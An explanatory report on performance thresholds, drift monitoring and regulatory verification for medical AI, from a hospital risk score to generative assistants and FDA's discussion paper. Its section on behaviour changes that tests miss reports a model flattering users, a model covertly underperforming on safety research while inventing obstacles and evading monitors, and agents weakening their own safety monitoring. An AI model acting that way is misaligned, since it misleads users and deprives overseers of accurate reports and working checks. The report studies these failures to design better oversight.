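Chance approvals accumulate across updates as false alarms do across drift tests. If the provider submits twenty useless updates and tests each one for improvement independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The provider can use the Bonferroni correction to divide the 5% error budget equally among all twenty updates, leaving 0.25% for each. It then needs about twice as many test patients to keep an 80% chance of approving a given good update. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the provider can halve the allowance each time, using 2.5% for the first update and 1.25% for the second. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the twentieth update the allowance is about one in 21 million. BAC avoids such small allowances by restoring the budget after a while.

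An error budget limits mistaken approvals but not the losses that the rule permits, so ten correctly approved updates that each lose one point still add up to a ten-point loss. A rule therefore needs both an error budget and a suitable version to compare updates against.

Chance can also inflate a model's results before the provider submits anything. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that standard tests for comparing two models assume that someone chose the pair before looking at the results. Suppose the provider trains twenty equally good candidates and picks the one with the highest sensitivity on the test patients. If each comparison has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the winner will look about 2.8 points better than it is. A final test on other patients removes this bias.

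Correcting for many tests can make matters worse if the rule releases every update not proven harmful. In an example from *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), an update loses 20 points when the rule tolerates a loss of five, and the standard error is ten points. A rule that blocks an update only when its loss is proven to exceed the limit releases this one 56% of the time. A rule that requires proof that the loss is within the limit releases it 0.08% of the time. Correcting the first rule for many tests raises the evidence needed to block an update, so it releases more harmful ones.

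### Reusing one test set

The hospital needs more than six months to collect 200 events, so the provider will want to reuse the same reference patients for every update, even though later versions can overfit to them.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that includes FDA staff, simulated a developer who exploits the reuse of test data (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, whenever one passed, pushed further in the same direction. With each test at the 10% significance level and no correction for multiple testing, at least one harmful change passed in 75% of runs. The final tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

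Chance approvals account for part of this, since fifty independent tests at the 10% level would pass at least one harmful change more than 99% of the time. The simulation shows how misleading a reused test set can become, but it doesn't separate chance from deliberate fitting.

The remedy proposed by Feng, Pennello and colleagues is to tell the developer only whether each update is approved or rejected. The developer can still use these answers to choose the next update. Over 15 updates there are 32,767 tests that the developer might face, depending on the earlier answers, and dividing the error budget equally would leave a tiny share for each. When an update is approved, the researchers therefore pass its share of the budget on to later tests, and they also allow for the similarity between successive versions. This kept the chance of any bad approval at 10%. In a second simulation, with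 a well-meaning developer and 800 test cases, an average of two updates were approved with the standard correction and 5.5 with the best new method. The final AUROC was 0.75 with the standard correction and 0.80 with the new method.

Testing on fresh data is a simpler remedy, because nobody can have fitted a model to patients who arrived after it was final. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies this to AI systems that analyse experiments. Software tests each proposed version on newly simulated data, and the chance of ever deploying a version with too many false positives stays below a preset limit, however many updates there are. Simulation can supply any number of cases with known answers, but a hospital has to wait for new patients.

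*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of outcomes needed to compare two versions. Where both versions give the same prediction, neither can be more accurate, so staff need to label only the cases where the versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of patients, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.5 points, so a rule that allows a larger loss needs no labels. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. For updates that needed some, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

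The label-free shortcut would be dangerous for the hospital score because only 2% of patients deteriorate, which is 200 of the 10,000 reference patients. If the old and new versions disagree on 0.5% of the reference patients, they disagree on 50. If all 50 were deteriorations that only the old version caught, accuracy would fall by 0.5 percentage points and sensitivity by 25.

### Forgetting after retraining

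Retraining on recent patients can also make a model worse at cases that have become rare. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that such forgetting can create blind spots for rare conditions and particular patient groups.

*Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) measured the effect in a model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers trained it on one data set, then on pathology images, and then retested it on the first. Performance on the first data set fell by more than 50% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. The drop was more than 20% with a variant of LoRA and 5% with the researchers' own method. Moving to a different medical field is a much harsher test than retraining the hospital score on another quarter's patients, so these figures are closer to a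 worst case.

Updates made for privacy can do similar damage. *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records* tested ways to remove patients' records from a trained COVID-19 screening model. With one existing method, AUROC fell from 0.880 to 0.869 after 1% of records were removed, and to 0.799 after 10%. A provider that handles deletion requests in small batches could accumulate such losses without planning a change to the model.

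An average can completely hide forgetting. Suppose ten of the hospital's 200 reference events come from a rare condition. The old score detects eight of the ten and the retrained one detects three, but the retrained score detects five more of the common events, so overall sensitivity stays at 85%.

A separate test for the rare condition would help, but ten cases are too few to prove that an update is safe. Even if both versions detected the condition in the same patients, the true loss could be as high as 26 points at 95% confidence. To show a loss below five points, the provider would need at least 59 cases with no new misses, which would take the hospital more than three years to collect. Old cases of the rare condition are therefore worth keeping even when the rest of the test set needs replacing.

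Burgon and colleagues propose a measure of "retention", the new version's average performance on earlier data sets, with older sets counting for less. With the weights in their study, the original set would count for under 0.2% of the score after twelve updates. A condition that appears mainly in the original data could then have almost no effect on the score. The weights are adjustable, but a provider would do better to report performance on rare conditions separately.

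One way to prevent forgetting is to mix old cases into the new training data, a technique called replay. *Robust Disease Prognosis via Diagnostic Knowledge Preservation* found that models retrained to predict the course of a disease became sharply worse at diagnosing it if they lacked the full diagnostic data, while replay preserved both abilities. Another way is to limit how much of the model can change. When Burgon and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a chest X-ray model, retention stayed fairly stable, but performance on new patients gradually fell.

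The loss may be easy to repair. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which brief training on a few old examples restored the lost performance, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than erased. But until the provider makes the correction, patients with the rare condition get worse predictions.

The risk that a model will forget what it has learned is a weak reason never to update it. The hospital study *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that a model updated after detected shifts did better during the COVID-19 pandemic than one that was never updated. Longer training periods caused forgetting and overfitting, so the gain depended on how the model was retrained.

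### What existing plans require on cumulative change

FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Together, these comparisons address the declines in the first two simulations. They can still miss a decline if a score improves to 91% and then loses two points at a time, because each version can be close to the last one and no worse than the original. The sample plan for the hospital score has the same gap, and comparing each new version with the best approved version would close it.

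A manufacturer could meet FDA's recommendation on statistical tests by testing each update at the 5% level, without limiting the total chance of error across updates. The guidance is stronger on keeping test data separate and up to date, but it weakens this protection by allowing a failed test to be repeated, because investigating the failure can reveal far more about the test patients than learning only that the update failed.

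The plan's impact assessment can only predict the cumulative effect of its modifications. If the manufacturer later applies to make a change outside the plan, it should summarise the updates already made. FDA wants to understand the device's current performance but doesn't intend to review the adequacy of those updates again. This is less scrutiny than the periodic expert analysis that Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest.

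According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator, the NMPA, instead has the manufacturer compare a retrained model with the last registered version. The device must not learn while in use. A statistically significant difference in performance makes the update a major change, which needs a new submission. After a minor change, the registered version remains the reference, so small losses can't accumulate indefinitely.

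A small test set can make a large loss look minor. Suppose the registered hospital score flags 170 of 200 events. The retrained score misses 20 of these but catches 10 others, for a total of 160. Sensitivity has fallen by five percentage points, but the difference isn't significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The provider could therefore install the update without a submission, though testing on more patients would have made this less likely.

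For the hospital score, a stricter plan would limit the chance of a bad approval to 5% a year, or 1.25% for each of four updates. If an update is as good as the version it replaces, and the two disagree on 4.5% of events, as in the earlier example, the provider would need about 475 fresh events for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below three points. The hospital has about 91 events a quarter, so the provider would need to pool data from six similar hospitals. With one update a year, the provider would need about 310 events. One hospital could supply these, but only if the provider kept most of that year's events out of the training data.

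## Whether thresholds can be set for general-purpose models and agents

Pooling data from several hospitals works for the score because everyone agrees on how to count the patients who deteriorated and those the score flagged. Suppose the hospital also buys an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. Staff use it to summarise records, draft discharge letters and ask about drugs, and it can book follow-up appointments in other software. The hospital can easily count the assistant's answers, but deciding which ones are errors and how many errors are too many is much harder.

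### What is missing without a single task

A limit on the score's sensitivity depends on a known patient population, a recorded outcome for each patient and a tested version to compare with. All three are uncertain for the assistant.

Suppose the assistant gets 98% of summaries and 90% of drug questions right, and summaries make up 80% of its work. Its overall accuracy is 96.4%. If staff start asking more about drugs, so that the two tasks are equally common, accuracy falls to 94%. A limit of 95% would then raise an alarm even though the assistant hasn't changed. But if accuracy on drug questions falls to 80% while their share of the work falls to 10%, overall accuracy is still 96.2% and no alarm sounds.

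Separate limits for the two tasks would solve this, but staff can also make requests that nobody listed. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's view that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample.

Many requests also have no single right answer. Two good discharge letters can differ in nearly every sentence, and the assistant may write both for the same request. Doctors will agree that a letter with the wrong dose is bad, but they may disagree about one that leaves out a minor test result. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on who reviews the letters.

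A system can change after it is tested, even without retraining. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists prompts, guardrails and document retrieval among the parts of a generative device that can change. If the device relies on another company's model, that company may also update the model on its own schedule.

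Agents carry out tasks in many steps, so it matters whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole task. If a booking takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of bookings without an error. If accuracy per step falls to 98%, it completes about 67%. A one-point margin for each step would therefore permit a 15-point loss on the whole task, unless the assistant detects and corrects its mistakes.

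### What monitors measure instead

One substitute for real outcomes is a fixed set of test questions. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms bring medical software to market, proposes rerunning such a test every night to detect unexpected changes to a cloud vendor's model.

Repeating the same questions makes a change easier to see. Suppose the hospital asks the assistant the same 500 questions every night. The assistant always gets 450 right and 30 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its nightly score averages 92% with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so a two-point drop would stand out immediately. With 500 new questions each night, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 points, and the same drop could easily be chance.

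However, the test covers only those 500 questions, and an answer that used to be right can become wrong when a treatment guideline changes. Innolitics reports that FDA names three further problems with public tests: contamination (the model saw the test during training), saturation (models score too highly for the test to distinguish them) and a lack of representativeness. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, suggests that manufacturers of some adaptable devices periodically rerun the test data from their original submission. This would help detect changes in a device, but it would not reveal that users had started asking different questions.

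The hospital could also track how often a safety filter flags an answer, but this rate can stay the same while more dangerous answers reach staff. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous, and the filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 1.8% of all answers. If the share of dangerous answers doubles, and new kinds of question reduce the proportion the filter catches to 40%, it still flags about 1.8%. But dangerous answers that reach staff rise from 0.2% of all answers to 1.2%.

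Automated graders, usually other language models, can score far more answers than people can, but they make errors too, and their providers update them. In the table, a grader's scores first understate a decline and then do not show it at all.

| | Good answers | Good answers the grader passes | Bad answers the grader passes | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
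| The assistant gets worse | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82.0% |
| The grader's provider updates it | 80% | 98% | 50% | 88.4% |

According to Innolitics, FDA believes that a language model used as a grader should, like a human expert, be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Independence makes shared blind spots less likely, but it doesn't prevent the grader's judgments from changing over time. The hospital would have to keep the grader on one version and regularly rerun it on answers that clinicians have already judged.

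Clinicians can also review a random sample of current answers, which is the most trustworthy of these measures but a poor way to detect rare dangerous answers. If they review 200 answers in a month and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a month with 10,000 answers, that would be almost 150 dangerous ones. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need to review about 3,000 answers without finding a dangerous one.

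### FDA's discussion paper on generative devices

FDA discussed these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

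FDA suggests judging the risk of each software function by what it does and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. What a function does ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. In the examples that Innolitics takes from the paper, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both are only advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

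FDA would look at what an output does in practice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account, notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so a product can move along the first axis while a patient is using it.

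The grid helps decide how much evidence a device needs, but it sets no performance limits. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the first axis to the probability of harm in ordinary risk analysis, because errors are more likely to cause harm when people supervise less. The comparison is reasonable, but a device's independence does not measure how often it is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA does not say what scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

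FDA's questions about monitoring, as Arnold & Porter and Hall Render describe them, include these:

- Could FDA accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards?
- When should manufacturers repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review sampled outputs, or monitor for drift?
- Could software agents do some of the supervising, given that someone would have to evaluate them too?
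- How should manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies divide the work?
- How should a manufacturer detect and assess changes to another company's model?

FDA suggests supplying the missing baseline by having the manufacturer test the finished device before sale and repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompts or guardrails. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might cover some of these changes, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative systems are hard to specify in advance. When another company supplies the model, the manufacturer can't describe updates which that company hasn't yet designed.

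For tasks without a single right answer, FDA is considering comparing the system with either a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or, in a phrase quoted by Innolitics, "a median clinician in practice". This could give the hospital's assistant a threshold. Suppose reviewers who don't know who wrote each letter find serious errors in 3% of doctors' discharge letters, and the rule allows the assistant's rate to be at most one percentage point higher. If the assistant is exactly as good as the doctors, a test would need about 3,600 letters from each to have an 80% chance of proving that the assistant meets the limit. FDA asks how manufacturers should set sample sizes. Lenz notes that FDA does not discuss an earlier step, which is how a manufacturer would define the design requirements from which acceptance criteria should follow.

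### Disagreements over FDA's ideas

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The most consequential dispute is over whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports doing so. A study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also argues that such studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. That cost is relevant, though Innolitics's clients would benefit from lowering it.

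Lenz doubts that FDA would go through with the exchange. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. Existing quality rules also require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

Clinicians and patient advocates also want more monitoring, but that doesn't mean they want less testing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Replacing some testing with monitoring makes sense only if monitoring would find serious errors quickly. If the hospital reviews 200 answers a month, it could easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 500 answers. The FDA would have more reason to accept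 that uncertainty where errors are mild or staff check each output than where a patient acts on the advice alone.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It argues that two manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage firms to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. The Chamber, which represents device makers and developers of general-purpose models, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also opposes treating every function for patients as riskier. FDA is concerned that patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer, so treating these functions as riskier seems a sound starting point unless the manufacturer shows that a qualified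 person checks the output first.

Responsibility is also disputed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care organisations want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. Owens also wants vendors to ensure that products keep working, and hospitals to vet them and use them responsibly. But the company that sells an assistant may know little about the underlying model.

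FDA suggests that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to give notice of updates. A device manufacturer could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose it, so a contract that fixes the model's version may protect a hospital more reliably.

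### Models that learn during use

Repeating the original tests after each change works only if someone knows when the model has changed. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers models that would keep updating their parameters from everyday use. Such a model could gain a capability it lacked during testing, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or lose a trained restraint. In one example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software firm adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's ordinary use then gradually and unintentionally makes the model discriminate.

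Learning after deployment would weaken several kinds of rule. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the computing power spent on training to identify some of the models they cover, but that figure would become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Audits done before release would become outdated, and rules on companies' conduct during development would miss later changes. If each user's copy learned separately, testing would become expensive, since asking a million copies 500 questions each every night would mean grading 500 million answers.

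Wilf-Townsend expects pressure on regulators to require continuous monitoring, examine individual users' copies, extend duties to users and the firms that adapt models, or regulate how developers let models change. Monitoring each copy could intrude on users' privacy, and most users know far less than developers about finding and preventing faults.

Limits on learning itself look the most practical, because they would work like an automatic version of a PCCP. The assistant could learn a doctor's preferred letter format, for example, but software would reject any update that failed a fixed set of safety tests. This approach requires developers to be able to permit some kinds of learning and block others, and Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether they can.

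In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The coding company Cursor was updating its Tab model, which suggests code edits, several times a day, but Tab is a specialised tool. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the FDA had approved no continuously learning medical device by November 2024.

Many assistants have memory features that carry information about a user into later sessions without changing the model's parameters. Two doctors can therefore get different answers from the same version of a frozen model, which is a milder form of the problem. The hospital should test the assistant both with realistic memories loaded and with none.

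### Behaviour changes that tests can miss

An ordinary update has already caused a failure of this kind. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. It thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

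A threshold for user approval would not have blocked this ChatGPT update, because the users in the trial liked it. Complaints revealed its sycophancy within days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. A hospital assistant with a few hundred might draw too few complaints to show a pattern. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. So a company can now set a threshold for sycophancy, but only because it has already recognised the fault.

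A more recent case would have been hard to catch with any limit on average performance. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or research to improve AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

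Staff could measure this fault only if they suspected it and gave the assistant the same records under both descriptions. A regulator could set a limit on the gap between the two results, but the test would need about 390 independent facts under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of six points. Someone would also have to choose which descriptions to compare, and a model could behave differently on many other kinds of work.

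An agent may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring applied to them. Monitoring software should therefore run where the agent can't change it, like the separate checkers that enforce run-time limits.

### Thresholds for narrow uses

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model for only a few tasks doesn't need a threshold for everything the model can do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA to evaluate specific tasks under a defined intended use instead of general "competency". Coglianese and Crum, who oppose fixed rules for AI in general, also accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks. FDA's approach is compatible with this, because the agency would test the finished device as people will use it, in proportion to its risk. The limits for the hospital's assistant might look like this.

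| Use | Possible threshold | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a patient's current drugs | At least 98% of the drugs on a pharmacist's list, and no more than 1% false entries | The pharmacist's list may contain errors |
| Drafting discharge letters | Serious errors at most one point more common than in doctors' letters | Small differences take thousands of letters to detect |
| Booking appointments | At least 97% of whole bookings correct, with no access to other functions | A correct booking may still displace a more urgent patient |
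| Answering any question from staff | Separate limits for known dangers, such as wrong doses | Nobody can list every danger |

Staff can check the outcomes of the first and third uses, so these uses can be monitored much like the hospital score. A numerical threshold can therefore suit the same general-purpose model in one product but not in another.

This approach works only if the product stays within its intended use. FDA's proposed tests include whether a device keeps to its scope when users try to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts off topic, and refusing legitimate requests would also count against a device. The manufacturer can design the product so that it is easier to keep within scope. Innolitics describes software from the company UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol. The protocol could have strict limits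 even if the wording of the conversation varied.

Accounts differ on whether that product counts as generative. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. The two accounts may classify UpDoc's software differently. Either way, there is very little experience with thresholds for generative devices in regulated use.

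Consumer chatbots are the hardest case because people can ask them about anything and, as MedTech Dive reports, they currently fall outside FDA's oversight. A regulator could still require separate limits for known failures such as sycophancy and dangerous medical advice. After each serious incident, the company would add a test for the new failure and keep the old ones. These tests would always lag behind the model's behaviour, so the company would also need people to read samples of real conversations, with users' privacy protected. Someone would need the authority to stop a release when those readers find a problem that no test measures.

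## How a regulator could verify compliance

A release test or a drift monitor protects people only if the firm uses it. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, which assesses two checklists for government purchases of AI, argues that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection. An inspector checking the hospital score would have to verify four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
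|---|---|---|
| The monitor exists and runs | Monitoring plan, software settings, tamper-evident log | A plan describes intentions, and a log omits whatever never reached it |
| It would detect a relevant shift | Held-out tests, trials with a deliberately introduced shift | The provider may have tuned the monitor to the shifts in the trial |
| Staff acted on its alarms | Times of alarms, investigations and suspensions | Staff can close an alarm without investigating it |
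| The running version is the approved one | Fingerprint of the model file, outputs compared with a stored copy | The file the inspector sees may not be the one that answers users |

A provider could satisfy three of these and still fail to protect patients, for example by running a good monitor on the approved version but sending its alarms to an inbox that nobody reads.

### Plans and tamper-evident logs

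A regulator can easily obtain the monitoring plan that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires, but the plan shows only what the provider intended. A safeguard can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name, the discovery led to a retroactive downgrade in one category of chemical and biological risk.

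A tamper-evident log is better evidence. Suppose the hospital's monitor writes an entry every night with the number of patients, the software version and the test results. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from the entry's text that changes if any character does. If the provider sends the latest hash to the regulator every night, the regulator could detect a rewritten entry from March, because the hashes since then would no longer match the ones it received. A year's log should have 365 entries, so an inspector could find an eleven-month gap by counting them.

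The inspector has to compare the log with something the provider doesn't control, such as the hospital's own count of admissions, because an entry could have been wrong when the monitor wrote it. For example, if a fault disconnected half the wards, the monitor could still record normal results every night for the other half.

An inspector investigating a new concern also needs the original inputs and outputs, because the monitor's results cover only what the provider chose to measure. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* treats the choice of what to store as an open problem for self-driving cars, which process data very quickly. The hospital score handles so little data that the provider could keep all of it.

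### How many records to check

Inspectors can rarely read every record. Let a violation be any record that shows a broken rule, such as an alert that the software should have sent but didn't. If a share p of all records contain one, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

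p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 records, the limit is about 0.1%. It rises quickly if the inspector finds anything.

| Violations found | Upper limit with 300 records | Upper limit with 3,000 records | Records needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 7,800 |

The limit applies only to the records from which the inspector drew the sample. The hospital score covers 18,250 patients a year. Suppose the provider has lost 250 of their records and supplies the other 18,000. A sample of 3,000 with no violations still allows for about 18 violations among the 18,000, and each of the 250 missing records could also contain one. The true rate could then be as high as 268 in 18,250, or 1.5%. Losing 1.4% of the records has therefore made the guarantee about 15 times weaker. Records that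 go missing during a fault are also especially likely to contain violations.

The calculation is worthless if the provider picks the sample, because the provider could hand over 3,000 clean records even if the other 15,000 all contained violations. The inspector should choose the record numbers at random, and only after the provider has sent the hash of the complete log, so that nobody can remove violations from the chosen records undetected.

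How the inspector spreads the sample also affects the chance of finding a short lapse. Suppose a system produces 50 records a day and its monitor was off for one week in the year. A random 3,000 of the year's records would include nearly 60 from that week. Taking every record from 60 random days would also give 3,000 records, but would have a 28% chance of missing the week altogether.

A clean sample is weak evidence that the score works well. Among 3,000 patients only about 60 deteriorate, so sensitivity measured on them would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. To check performance, the inspector should review every deterioration in the year, which would give 365 cases and a margin of under four points.

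### Trials with a deliberately introduced shift

The most direct way to test whether a monitor would detect a shift is to give it data with a known shift. The inspector could take ten-day batches of stored records, raise one input by a quarter of a standard deviation in each, and run them through a copy of the monitor. The inspector would also have to run the unaltered batches, because otherwise a monitor that always raised an alarm would pass.

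Suppose the rule requires a detection rate of at least 90%. A monitor with exactly that rate would detect 29 shifts in a row only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so 29 successes out of 29 are good evidence that the true rate is higher. However, this test would often fail monitors that meet the requirement. A monitor that detects 94% of such shifts would detect all 29 only about 17% of the time. Allowing one miss would require 46 trials for similarly strong evidence, but a year contains only 36 separate ten-day batches. The inspector could resample patients to make more batches, but these would overlap and so provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones.

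The inspector should choose the shifts after the provider has fixed the monitor's settings. Some trials should change the outcomes but keep the inputs the same, for instance by marking some unflagged patients as having deteriorated. A monitor that compares only inputs will fail these trials, and it should fail them if the provider has claimed that it detects concept drift.

A trial on a copy doesn't show that the installed monitor is connected to the hospital's data. Knight Capital also had a position limit, but it wasn't connected to anything. The inspector could test the connection by sending a batch of clearly marked fictitious patient records through the live system, with one laboratory value in the wrong units, and checking whether the alarm reaches the person named in the plan. This would go further than what the UK's financial regulator describes doing in its review of trading firms'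 self-assessments.

Some failures are hard to reproduce in a trial, and a trial covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* asks how anyone could notice the first signs of forgetting or cheating in a system that keeps learning and still does well on its main performance measure.

### Whether anyone acted on an alarm

A well-set monitor raises few alarms, so the inspector can check for each one whether the hospital and the provider met their deadlines for suspending alerts and investigating. A real suspension leaves traces outside the provider's records, since nurses stop receiving alerts. An entry such as "investigated, no fault found" is harder to judge, but the inspector can repeat a few investigations from stored data. The inspector should also check a year without alarms, because someone may have raised the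 threshold.

Human review can also exist in name only. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports remarks by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that runs a reporting network for medical device problems. He gives the example of an X-ray that a clinician must look at after AI has interpreted it. A brief glance satisfies the rule but doesn't show the hospital how often clinicians catch serious errors. An inspector could measure this by adding 50 images with known errors to a set of test cases. If clinicians catch 30, the review stops about 60% of such errors.

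Schabacker also wants hospitals to settle who has authority over a device before they introduce it. According to Health Data Management, this means deciding who can override it immediately, who decides whether to suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to use again. A hospital can test these arrangements with a drill, which would give an inspector better evidence than an organisation chart.

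### Whether the running version is the approved one

If the model runs on the hospital's own server, the inspector can compute a hash of the model file and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Changing one parameter changes the hash. The inspector also has to check the settings used with the model, because a different alert cut-off can change sensitivity as much as retraining does.

Checking hashes is harder when a system adapts. Under a change control plan, the regulator would need a hash for every version the provider installs. A continuously learning score might have a new hash after every patient. In that case, the provider could record each update in order, so that an inspector could repeat the updates from the approved version and check whether the result matches the version in use.

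Many systems run on the provider's computers, and the customer sees only the answers. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that users of such systems may not get the model named in the compliance documents. For the hospital score, the inspector could submit a few hundred stored patient records and compare the predicted risks with those from an approved copy. A language model is harder to check because its answers to the same prompt can vary, but researchers have developed several statistical tests for this.

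- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The method detected changes as small as a single step of further training, but it works only if the provider discloses these probabilities.
- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy, then records where the service's answer ranks among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly.
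- *KBF* (2026) looks for questions that the official model answers in a stable and distinctive way. In simulations where a reseller sent some requests to another model, it detected the substitution 95% of the time when the share was as low as 15%.

All of these tests need a trustworthy reference, so a regulator would have to keep a copy of the approved model or have protected access to one. The tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider may serve the right model with a different set-up from the auditor's, and that a test against a single reference set-up treats such legitimate differences as substitution.

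Cryptography offers stronger evidence. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and several partners, describes a system called FlashProve. The provider first commits to a particular model and can then attach a proof to each answer showing that this model produced it, without revealing the model's parameters. The regulator would still have to check that the provider committed to the approved model.

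*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. The developers don't promise that their paper, the protocol they verified and the software that runs all match.

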